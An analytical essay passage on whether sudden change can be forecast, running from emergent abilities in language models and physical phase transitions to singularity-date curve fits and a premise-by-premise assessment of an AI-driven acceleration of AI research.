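
### Sudden abilities in AI programs

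In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg argued that AI programs should have phase transitions. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains their example of a program that searches a tree of choices for one correct path. Suppose the path is 100 steps long, with ten options at every step, and the program's filter fails to reject each wrong option with probability p. Each wrong option explored then leads to 10p more on average, so the critical value of p is 10%. By Luu's formula, the program has to examine about 465 positions if p is 9%, about 2,300 if p is 10%, and about 680,000 if p is 11%.

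An engineer who improved the filter from 11% to 9% would see a hopeless program become a fast one. Yet the improvement itself was small, and anyone who had measured p could have predicted its effect. (The finite depth of the tree makes the change steep instead of infinitely sharp. Simulations of a related kind of program, on networks of 100 nodes, were visibly rounded in the same way.)

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, seemed to show something similar. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They called the change a phase transition, citing Huberman and Hogg. On a test of short sums and multiplications, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about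 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. For LaMDA, another family of models, the rise came at about 10²³.

Water always boils at the same temperature at a given pressure, but these two thresholds for one test differ by a factor of five. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds, and noted that other researchers had soon produced the ability to follow instructions in smaller models of a different design.

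*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring method creates the jump. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L digits of an answer right with probability p^L. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes figures for three-digit addition that show the effect. The last column gives the per-digit accuracy that would produce these scores if every answer had three digits.

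| Parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model | Sums completely right | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The jump from 8% to 80% came with a more than 13-fold increase in size from the second model to the third. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 percentage points for each doubling in size between the first two models and by about 13 points between the last two, so progress on this measure was slowing.

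Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored LaMDA's answers by the probability it gave to the correct option, the jumps in performance disappeared. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small GPT-3 models did better than chance at arithmetic. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

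This explains why many of the jumps looked unpredictable, but they can still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with only two of its three digits right, so usefulness can rise as abruptly as the strict score. Anyone who tracks the gradual measure gets advance notice of that rise.

### Jumps that better measurements do not remove

Some jumps remain even when performance is scored on a gradual scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots test results against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two broad tests of knowledge, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value, whether the scoring was strict or gradual. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score accounts for some reported jumps but not all.

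The clearest recent evidence comes from following individual models through training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random values. On a simple task of repeating a pattern, the probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of the run.

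The jump came at different times in different runs of same-sized models, and in some runs of the smaller models it never came. It came earlier on average in larger models, and it occurred in all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model uses to make a prediction. When they copied the patterns from later in training into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the missing ability.

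These runs resemble supercooled water, which freezes at unpredictable moments under identical conditions. They also show how a jump can disappear in an average. If each of ten models acquires an ability suddenly but at a different time, their average score rises in ten small steps. The reverse can happen when a laboratory trains only one model of each size, because luck may then look like a critical size. (Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one example at a time, since different examples of a task emerged at slightly different points.)

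*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch abruptly back and forth between ways of responding during training, even when this is measured on a continuous scale, while their scores on ten common datasets stay stable. Broad benchmarks can therefore fail to show abrupt changes in behaviour. Such a change may also be temporary, and it need not make a model more capable.

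To test whether a sudden change is a phase transition in the physical sense, researchers usually vary the size of the system and check whether the change becomes sharper as theory predicts. A steep curve alone is not enough evidence. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies this test to "grokking", in which a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones. The task was arithmetic with remainders after division by a number p. Over 350 training runs, results for different values of p fell close to a single curve after rescaling. The relevant size was p, which sets the size of the task, rather than the number of artificial neurons. This is much stronger evidence for a phase transition than one jump on a benchmark, but it comes from a toy problem.

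Krakauer and colleagues object that most talk of emergence in language models has little to do with the scientific concept. In physics, emergence means that a system can be described in new and simpler terms, as a fluid can be described without following each molecule. This need not involve any sudden change. They would want evidence that the model has reorganised internally in a way that allows such a description. The attention patterns provide only a little of this evidence, because they explain single skills and not general intelligence.

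### From a threshold to a forecast

Forecasting a phase transition requires a named control variable, its critical value and a measurement of how far away that value is. Forecasting the date also requires the speed at which the variable is changing. All of this is easy to obtain for a random network, where the control variable is the average number of links per node and the critical value is 1. If the average is 0.8 and rises by 0.05 a year, the giant cluster starts to form in four years, and two years later it contains 18% of the nodes.

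For language models, the amount of computing used in training is a control variable that developers can measure. Its critical value is uncertain, but this may not matter much. If developers increased computing fourfold every year, the fivefold difference in critical value between GPT-3 and LaMDA would shift the date by only 14 months. Predicting the critical value is harder for an ability that no model has shown yet. GPT-3's developers found that their largest model failed a test of word meanings, and suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, a model of the same general type later passed the test with about eight times as much computing. Nobody could have predicted that threshold from the earlier results, because they were all at the level of chance.

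Training loss may be a better control variable than the amount of computing, since it also reflects the quality of the data and the model's design. But researchers still have to find each ability's critical loss from models that have already passed it. Repeating the training of a small model partly addresses this problem. If an ability appears in one run out of ten, the developer has some warning that larger models will acquire it reliably. A single run would probably not have given that warning.

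Nobody has a comparable measurement for technology or society as a whole. Adams named three variables without measuring them, and Kapitza got his critical date by fitting a curve to population over time. Jumps in single abilities don't show that the whole jumps too, because if a hundred abilities each appear suddenly but on different dates, overall progress still looks fairly smooth. Overall progress would jump only if many abilities shared a critical value or if most of them depended on one ability.

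## Systems far from equilibrium: bifurcation and explosive regimes

In February 1873, Maxwell asked a Cambridge club, in *Science and Free Will*, whether the progress of physics favours determinism. He distinguished stable systems, in which a tiny difference now makes only a tiny difference later, from unstable ones, in which it can soon make a large difference. Nobody who knows the present state of an unstable system only approximately can predict its future. Maxwell's examples include a rock loosened by frost, "the little spark which kindles the great forest" and a small word that starts a war. In each case the system has stored energy, and the push that releases it may be too small to notice. Maxwell called such states "singular points" and thought that humans have more of them than lower organisms do.

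Nothing becomes infinite at these points, and Maxwell considered them rare enough for much of human conduct to remain predictable. In his example of the rock, frost loosens it over many winters, and then a gust of wind sends it down. Later theorists treat these two kinds of cause separately. An observer may be able to measure the slow cause and extend its trend, but can seldom foresee the gust, so a forecast of a sudden break has to rely on the slow cause.

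### Convection and a steady state that splits

A century later, the chemist Ilya Prigogine argued that instability can also create order. He studied nonequilibrium systems, which a steady flow of energy or matter keeps away from equilibrium. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on his 1977 award, he called the patterns that form in them "dissipative structures" to stress that they exist only together with their environment. The best-known example is a layer of liquid on a hot plate. If the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, heat passes through the liquid without moving it. Above a critical temperature difference, warm liquid rises, cool liquid sinks, and the layer divides into regular cells. In his essay *Order Through Fluctuation*, Prigogine explains that such structures grow from small random fluctuations that an instability amplifies.

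The simplest equation for this change is

dx/dt = mx − x³

Here x is the speed at which the liquid in a cell turns, positive for clockwise and negative for anticlockwise, and m measures how far the heating exceeds the critical level. If m is below 0, both terms push x back to zero. If m is above 0, the first term pushes x away from zero until the second balances it at √m or −√m. With m at 0.04 the liquid settles at a speed of 0.2 in one direction or the other, and with m at 0.25 it settles at 0.5. Mathematicians call this split of one stable state into two a bifurcation. As m increases past 0, the speed rises from zero without a jump, like the magnetisation of cooling iron.

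The equation is the same for both directions, so a disturbance too small to measure determines which way the liquid turns. In a real dish, a slight tilt may favour one direction. Adding a constant of 0.001 to the right-hand side represents such a tilt. The liquid then turns at a speed of 0.1 when m is still 0, and as m rises it continues smoothly in that direction. Someone who knew about the tilt could have predicted the direction.

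Physicists can calculate the critical temperature difference because they know the equations of fluid motion. Lord Rayleigh did so in 1916. For water at room temperature between two plates 5 millimetres apart, the modern version of his theory gives about 1°C. For plates a centimetre apart, it gives an eighth of that, because the threshold is inversely proportional to the cube of the depth. But even here, physicists can easily use the wrong equations. Rayleigh wanted to explain the cells that the French physicist Henri Bénard had observed in 1900. Bénard's thin layers had an open surface, and physicists later found that surface tension, which Rayleigh had left out, caused most of the motion.

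### Catastrophe theory and its critics

In *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* (1972), the French mathematician René Thom classified the ways in which a steady state can appear or vanish as conditions slowly change. For systems that always move towards a minimum of some quantity and depend on at most four conditions, he found only seven basic forms, which he called catastrophes.

The most widely used form, the cusp, is the convection equation with the tilt as a second condition:

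dx/dt = a + mx − x³

Suppose m stays at 1 while a rises slowly from −1. At first x also rises slowly. When a passes 0.385, the state that x was following disappears, and x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. Lowering a back to 0.385 does not reverse the jump; a must fall to −0.385 before x drops back. Supercooled water shows the same kind of hysteresis.

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the cusp to dogs that suddenly attack or flee, to stock market crashes and to prison riots. In the prison model, records such as the number of inmates reporting sick stood in for "tension". In 1977 and 1978 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann objected that Zeeman and others gave numbers to vague quantities, assumed the shape they claimed to find, and made predictions that were either wrong or too loose to test.

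Much of this criticism was fair. Thom's classification is mathematically sound, but it treats shapes as the same if they differ only by a smooth stretching or bending of the axes. It can therefore show what a jump looks like close up, but not the level of sickness among prisoners at which a riot starts. It also doesn't establish that a prison moves "downhill" towards anything. Thom himself saw the theory mainly as a way to understand forms, not to make numerical forecasts.

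### Running away to infinity

In the cusp, x jumps from one steady state to another. A small change in conditions can also leave a system with no steady state at all. The standard equation is

dx/dt = m + x²

With m at −0.01, there are two steady states. If x starts below 0.1, it settles at −0.1, and if it starts above 0.1, it runs away. As m rises to 0, the two states move together and merge. Above 0, there are no steady states and x always increases. The time it takes to go from minus infinity to plus infinity is the integral of 1/(m + x²) over that range, which is π/√m.

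If m is 0.01, the whole journey takes 31.4 units of time. x spends 29.4 of them between −1 and 1, then goes from 1 to infinity in about one unit. If m is 0.0001, the journey takes 314 units, but going from 1 to infinity still takes about one. A system just past the threshold can therefore seem almost at rest for a long time before it runs away. Once x is far above zero, m hardly matters and x follows the p = 2 hyperbola. Solomonoff's equation for the research community also combines a square with a constant, but in his model any positive budget leads to infinity, so there is no threshold.

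Thermal explosions behave in this way. A heap of reacting material produces heat, and the heat speeds up the reaction. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out in 1928 when such a heap explodes. As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed for every 10°C of warming, whereas the loss of heat to the surroundings only rises in proportion to the temperature difference. If u is the heap's temperature above its surroundings, then

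du/dt = (h × 2^(u/10) − u)/τ

Here τ is the heap's cooling time, and h is the temperature difference that the reaction would maintain if warming did not speed it up. The table uses τ = 1 hour and a heap that starts at the temperature of its surroundings.

| h | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5.0°C | the heap settles 10°C above its surroundings |
| 5.3°C | it settles 13.7°C above |
| 5.5°C | it explodes after about 20 hours |
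| 6.0°C | it explodes after about 9.4 hours |
| 10.0°C | it explodes after about 2.4 hours |

The 4% increase in h between the second row and the third makes the heap explode instead of staying warm. In the equation the temperature becomes infinite, but in a real heap the fuel runs out first. An engineer who has measured the reaction and the cooling can calculate both the threshold and the delay. Maxwell noted that chemists of his day knew too little about gun-cotton, an explosive, to do this. They looked for a kind that had never exploded in long and varied trials, rather than trying to predict when it would explode.

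The mathematicians Alexander Samarskii and Sergei Kurdyumov led a Moscow group that studied finite-time singularities, which they called "blow-up regimes". They found that the temperature can blow up in one small region while the surrounding material stays cold, if heat production rises steeply enough with temperature compared with conduction. Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about whether one firm could get far ahead similarly depends on whether improvements build on one another faster than they spread, and nobody has measured either rate for technology.

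### From physics to history

Prigogine's ideas reached history and social theory mainly through books for general readers. *The Self-Organizing Universe* (1980), by the Austrian systems theorist Erich Jantsch, presents everything from galaxies to cultures as a sequence of self-organising systems. Jantsch stressed that evolution is open-ended and set no date for its next step. In *Order Out of Chaos* (1984), Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers describe societies as systems with a great many possible bifurcations. They saw hope in this, because a small group may change the whole, but also danger, because no rule is permanently safe. Toffler, who wrote the foreword, thought the theory suited an age of accelerating social change because it deals with instability and with small causes that have massive effects.

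The philosopher Ervin Laszlo came closest to making a forecast. In *Evolution: The Grand Synthesis* (1987), he treated the upheavals of history as bifurcations and argued that people could steer the next one if they understood the process. He gave no date in that book, but in *The Chaos Point* (2006) he named 2012. He thought new technology was one of the forces that could destabilise a society.

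None of these authors expected the transition to come from machines more intelligent than people. They took from physics the idea that a society under stress may reorganise suddenly, but not the equations, so they had no way to calculate when this would happen.

Vinge did expect such machines, and he borrowed two images of sudden change from physics. In the first, the singularity approaches like "the shock in a compressible flow" as people accelerate through a critical speed. Pressure waves travel ahead of a slow aircraft at the speed of sound, so the air begins to move aside before it arrives. When the aircraft flies faster than sound, no wave can get ahead of it, and the pressure jumps across a very thin layer. The counterpart in society would be change that travels faster than any warning of it. But Vinge estimates in the same paragraph that the time a new idea takes to spread had fallen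 from decades to about 18 months. If so, warnings were also travelling faster, and it is unclear whether change would ever overtake them.

He also writes that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things", and uses this image to argue that people can still influence how the singularity begins, though he admits that they may not know which small actions would help. This is another example of Maxwell's singular point. Avalanche forecasters cannot predict which skier will set off a slide, but they can examine the layers of snow to identify dangerous slopes and close them.

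### Johansen and Sornette's critical date

Johansen and Sornette tried to calculate a date for the singularity. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), they used United Nations population figures for the last 2,000 years, estimates of world output, and share indices, including a Dow Jones series that others had extended back to 1790. Like von Foerster, they fitted curves that become infinite at a critical date, but they added waves that get shorter as that date approaches. They had reported the same pattern in stock markets ahead of crashes. In their best fit to population, each wave is about 37% as long as the one before. A peak 1,000 years before the critical date would be followed by others 369, 136 and 50 years before it.

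| Data | Curve | Critical date |
|---|---|---|
| World population | without waves | 2078 |
| World population | with waves, best fit | 2056 |
| World population | with waves, second-best fit | 2079 |
| Dow Jones | without waves | 2068 |
| Dow Jones | with waves | 2053 |
| S&P | without waves | 2067 |

Johansen and Sornette repeated the population fit on shortened versions of the data, mostly with similar results, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years. The version that ended in 1970 disagreed significantly with the others. The ten-year margin also excludes the second-best fit. The population curve has seven adjustable parameters, but the series has few points and, as they note, the figures for earlier centuries came from statistical models. For the Dow, they rejected most of the fits, partly because the waves lacked the frequency they had seen before crashes. The close agreement between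 2056 and 2053 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

The Dow fit also produced forecasts that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though these came with advice to take such extrapolations with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. On 1 December 2026 it closed at 50,935, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The forecast required growth of more than 16% a year after 2020, but the Dow has grown an average of just under 6% a year since the beginning of 2000.

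Population growth had already peaked by around 1970, about 80 years before the critical date. Johansen and Sornette reply that real systems always round off a singularity, and that 80 years is only 4% of the period they studied. They conclude that humanity may already have entered the transition. This is possible, but their argument makes the theory very hard to refute, because accelerating growth would support it and slowing growth would be taken as a sign that the rounding had begun. Their scenarios for what comes next include a severe recession, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, but not superhuman machines.

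Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou dated 14 economic crises from the Neolithic to 1975 and found that the dates converge on 2080, give or take 30 years. Four of the 14 belong to Great Britain, so the result depends heavily on which crises a historian counts. A chapter in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) applies the same kind of law to the evolution of dinosaurs, horses and sea urchins. The law allows the steps to get shorter, get longer or stay the same, so it does not by itself predict acceleration.

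### Panov's biospheric revolutions

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov extended the record to four billion years. His list begins with the origin of life and includes the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, farming, the fall of Rome, the steam age and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, supposes that such revolutions obey a scaling law. Dobrolyubov, in *Global Society as Singularity*, gives the formula

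tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where tₙ is the date of the nth revolution, T is the length of the whole period, and each interval is α times as short as the one before. For Panov's list, α is about 2.7. The intervals shrink to nothing at t*, the singularity.

The date depends on where the list starts. Slides by Korotayev (2017) give 2004 for the whole history of life and 2064 for human history alone. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) fitted a hyperbola to the frequency of the revolutions and got 2027. He got 2029 from a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil had used. Both curves account for about 99.9% of the variation.

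People know more about recent events and divide them more finely, which could produce such a fit. Suppose somebody lists one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million and so on down to 100. Each gap is 90% of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the frequency of events follows a perfect hyperbola that becomes infinite on the day the list is made. Somebody who used the same method in 1500 would have found a singularity in about 1500. Both lists date from around 2000.

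Korotayev replies that Modis and Panov worked independently and shared no sources. He also shows that their lists hardly correspond for most of the period between the first animals and modern humans. This defence seems mistaken to me, because if the curve came from the spacing, we would expect two lists of different events to give the same curve. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since microbes were the only life on Earth for a very long time, but the lists cannot show how much of it is.

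Extending the formula gives odd results in both directions. Extended backwards, it implies that the step before the origin of life lasted nearly seven billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. Panov takes this as a reason to consider that life's chemistry began elsewhere in the Galaxy. *Scaling Laws in Biological Evolution* describes estimates of this kind as "frankly on the borderline of science fiction". Extended forwards from 1991, Korotayev's curve with a singularity at the start of 2027 implies eight more revolutions by now, each comparable to the invention of farming, with four of them in 2026.

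Korotayev does not expect this either. He reads the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow, but others who accept the curve disagree about what follows it. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a "global polyfurcation", a branching into several possible futures, around the middle of the century. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire report that some contributors to the book they edited foresee a technological singularity, others foresee a logistic curve, and others see no pattern at all.

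### Warning signs without equations

Scientists who don't have equations for a lake or a climate sometimes look for signs that it is losing stability. One sign is slower recovery from small disturbances, which ecologists and climate scientists call critical slowing down. In the equation dx/dt = m + x², with m below 0, a small disturbance from the stable equilibrium fades at the rate 2√|m|. The rate is 2 at m = −1 and only 0.2 at m = −0.01, so recovery takes ten times as long. Disturbances then overlap, and the system's fluctuations become larger and slower.

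In principle, one could extrapolate the trend to the point where recovery stops, as Fermi did with his neutron counts. The recovery rate might, for example, fall from 1 to 0.8 in ten years while m rises steadily. If the system is about to split like the convection cells, the rate falls linearly and reaches zero in year 50. If it is about to lose its steady state altogether, the square of the rate falls linearly and reaches zero in year 28. Fermi knew from theory which quantity to plot, but without a theory, the same measurements are consistent with either date.

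The signs are also unreliable. Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested them on plankton records from lakes around the world in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), and found that most did no better than chance. Recovery can slow for other reasons, and a large enough shock can cause a transition without any slowing beforehand. Even a fairly good sign gives many false alarms when transitions are rare. Suppose one period in 20 ends in a transition, and the sign appears before 80% of transitions but also in 20% of quiet periods. Out of 1,000 periods, it would appear before 40 transitions and in 190 quiet periods, so about five in six warnings would be false.

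It is unclear what recovery would mean for technology. An economist could measure how long output takes to return to its trend after a recession, but there have been few comparable recessions, and governments respond to them differently. Slower recovery might show that the old pattern of growth was becoming less stable, but not whether faster growth or a collapse was coming, because recovery can slow before either.

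## From comparison to forecast: the argument for AI, premise by premise

The growth equation dA/dt = gA^p appears in models of human population and in Li and colleagues' model of AI software. Whether the history of population growth supports a forecast about AI software depends on why the equation holds in each case. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished formal analogies from material ones. Two systems have a formal analogy if the same mathematics describes both, and a material analogy if they also share properties and similar causes connect those properties.

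A pendulum and a simple electrical circuit oscillate according to the same equation, so an engineer can use either one to calculate the behaviour of the other. But if the pendulum swings out to 90° on each side, each swing takes 18% longer than the equation predicts, because the force pulling it back no longer rises in proportion to the angle. The circuit has no such force, and a stronger current need not change the timing of its oscillations, but an engineer could not discover this difference from the shared equation alone.

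Hesse's own example was billiard balls and gas molecules. Both move and collide, but only the balls have colours. A physicist may not yet know whether molecules share some other property of the balls. Predictions concern such undecided properties. A prediction is reasonable if the property depends on causes that the two systems are known to share, and weak if a known difference between them affects those causes.

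A forecast about AI can therefore borrow an equation from physics, but the evidence that it applies has to come from AI research, or from something that works in the same way. The forecast of a sudden break has five premises:

1. AI does most of the work that improves AI.
2. The gains outweigh the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.
3. They continue to do so over a long range of improvement.
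4. Each trip round the loop is short.
5. The result is a break in something that matters outside the laboratory.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 33%.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. The share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Both figures come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by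 AI* reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review it.

Such shares are hard to translate into speed. Suppose a project consists of many equal tasks, and AI does some of them instantly while people take as long as before to do the rest. Automating 26% of the tasks makes the project only 1.35 times as fast. Automating 80% makes it five times as fast, 90% ten times, and 99% a hundred times. Most of the speed-up comes from the last few tasks, so a laboratory can automate much of its work before progress changes much. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reports, but the company's models were not improving eight times as fast.

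The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. From October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. But METR considered this figure very uncertain and thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

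This caution is reasonable because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also left most of the evidence that METR found most useful out of the published report, because it might help competitors. And progress can accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on a similar index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). AI did very little of the research at that time.

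Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. It is also unclear how much faster a laboratory progresses when its staff work faster. After a reported fourfold gain from an earlier model, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making research labour about five times as fast would be enough.

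At the end of November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, said advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He meant that AI systems help to develop later ones. He did not say how large the effect was, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) notes, so his statement is weaker evidence than METR's measurement at Anthropic.

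AI therefore does a large share of the work, and it has probably sped up at least one leading laboratory, but people still direct it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's findings. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This may change soon. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate METR's time horizons to projects of several months by mid-2028.

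### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Automation leads to lasting acceleration only if improvements add to research faster than new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure this balance. Doubling the effort eventually makes software 2^r times as good, or twice as good if r is 1 and four times as good if r is 2. "Twice as good" usually means that training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power.

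Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their only data on results was the average rate at which software in each field had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and, for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last lies entirely above 1.

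A count of papers in one field leaves out ideas that come from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which owe much to research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's growth after November 2022. Its spending on computing grew at 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency grew at 1.1. (These are continuous rates, so 0.69 means doubling every year.) If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort and staff one-third, effort grew at 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. But this measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere.

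Chan and colleagues point out a bias that makes estimates of r too high. The data come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some improvements work much better when there is more of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. If computing power stopped growing, research might achieve less than the estimates imply. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which biases r downward.

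### From r to the speed of acceleration

In the growth equation, p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures the benefit of extra research labour and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39. Chan and colleagues start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. With full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

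The threshold depends only on the ratio r = λ/β, but the pace of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. The λ value of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. Ho and Whitfill call such high values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its two parts.

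Like the multiplication factor k of a chain reaction, r has a threshold at 1. But software with r below 1 keeps improving without limit, at a falling percentage rate, whereas a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out. The table assumes that β is 1, which makes p equal to r, and that A initially grows by 7% a year.

| r or k | Growth rate of A once it has risen 100-fold | Average total length of a chain |
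|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% a year | 2 events |
| 0.9 | 4.4% a year | 10 events |
| 1 | 7% a year | no limit |
| 1.1 | 11% a year | no limit |

With r at 0.5, A still reaches 20 times its starting level after a century, although by then it is growing by only 1.6% a year.

A subcritical pile, which multiplies neutrons supplied from outside, is a closer parallel. Suppose AI does all the research and the computing power available to it grows at a steady rate c. If r is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at rc/(1 − r). Without feedback from better software, research labour would grow at the rate c and A at rc. The feedback therefore multiplies the growth rate of A by 1/(1 − r), the same formula as for the length of the chains. The factor is 2 for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9. An r slightly below 1 would rule out a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but progress could still become several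 times as fast as long as somebody kept adding chips.

### Whether experiments need more computers

All of this assumes that research needs only minds, but researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. If extra thought can replace experiments, for instance by helping researchers choose better tests, the threshold stays at r = 1. If it can't, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

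Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so how far each laboratory shifted towards computing shows how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. But experiments may have to grow with the size of the largest models, because small experiments may not show what works at full scale. When they allowed for this, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

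The two results lead to opposite forecasts from the same 27 data points (one for each laboratory and year), and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the laboratory used for training. In the model that implies a bottleneck, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

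Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which computing never blocks progress completely but accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Extra minds then add only a third as much, which divides every estimate of r by three. The central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and even the top of the interval for language models is barely above 1.

Progress could also accelerate greatly before a bottleneck stops the acceleration. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a version of the standard production function that limits the speed-up to a factor of about 30, however many superintelligent researchers a laboratory adds. This version has an elasticity of 0.83, which gives a limit of 2⁵, or 32, if both inputs have equal weight. With an elasticity of ½, as in the earlier example of hard substitution, the limit is only 2. At thirty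 times the speed, a year's progress would take 12 days, at least until ideas got harder to find, so a forecast depends on how low the limit is rather than on whether one exists.

The premise that gains outweigh rising difficulty is therefore plausible but far from established. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle part of the dispute. A laboratory could give researchers randomly sized computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could also test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones. These results would be much more informative than a better fit to the existing data.

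### How far the returns extend

Chalmers's 2010 argument rests on the claim that every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He used the term AI+ for a machine more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. If the claim is true, a series of designs leads from AI+ to AI++, unless something prevents it. As support, he observed that the relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing of importance.

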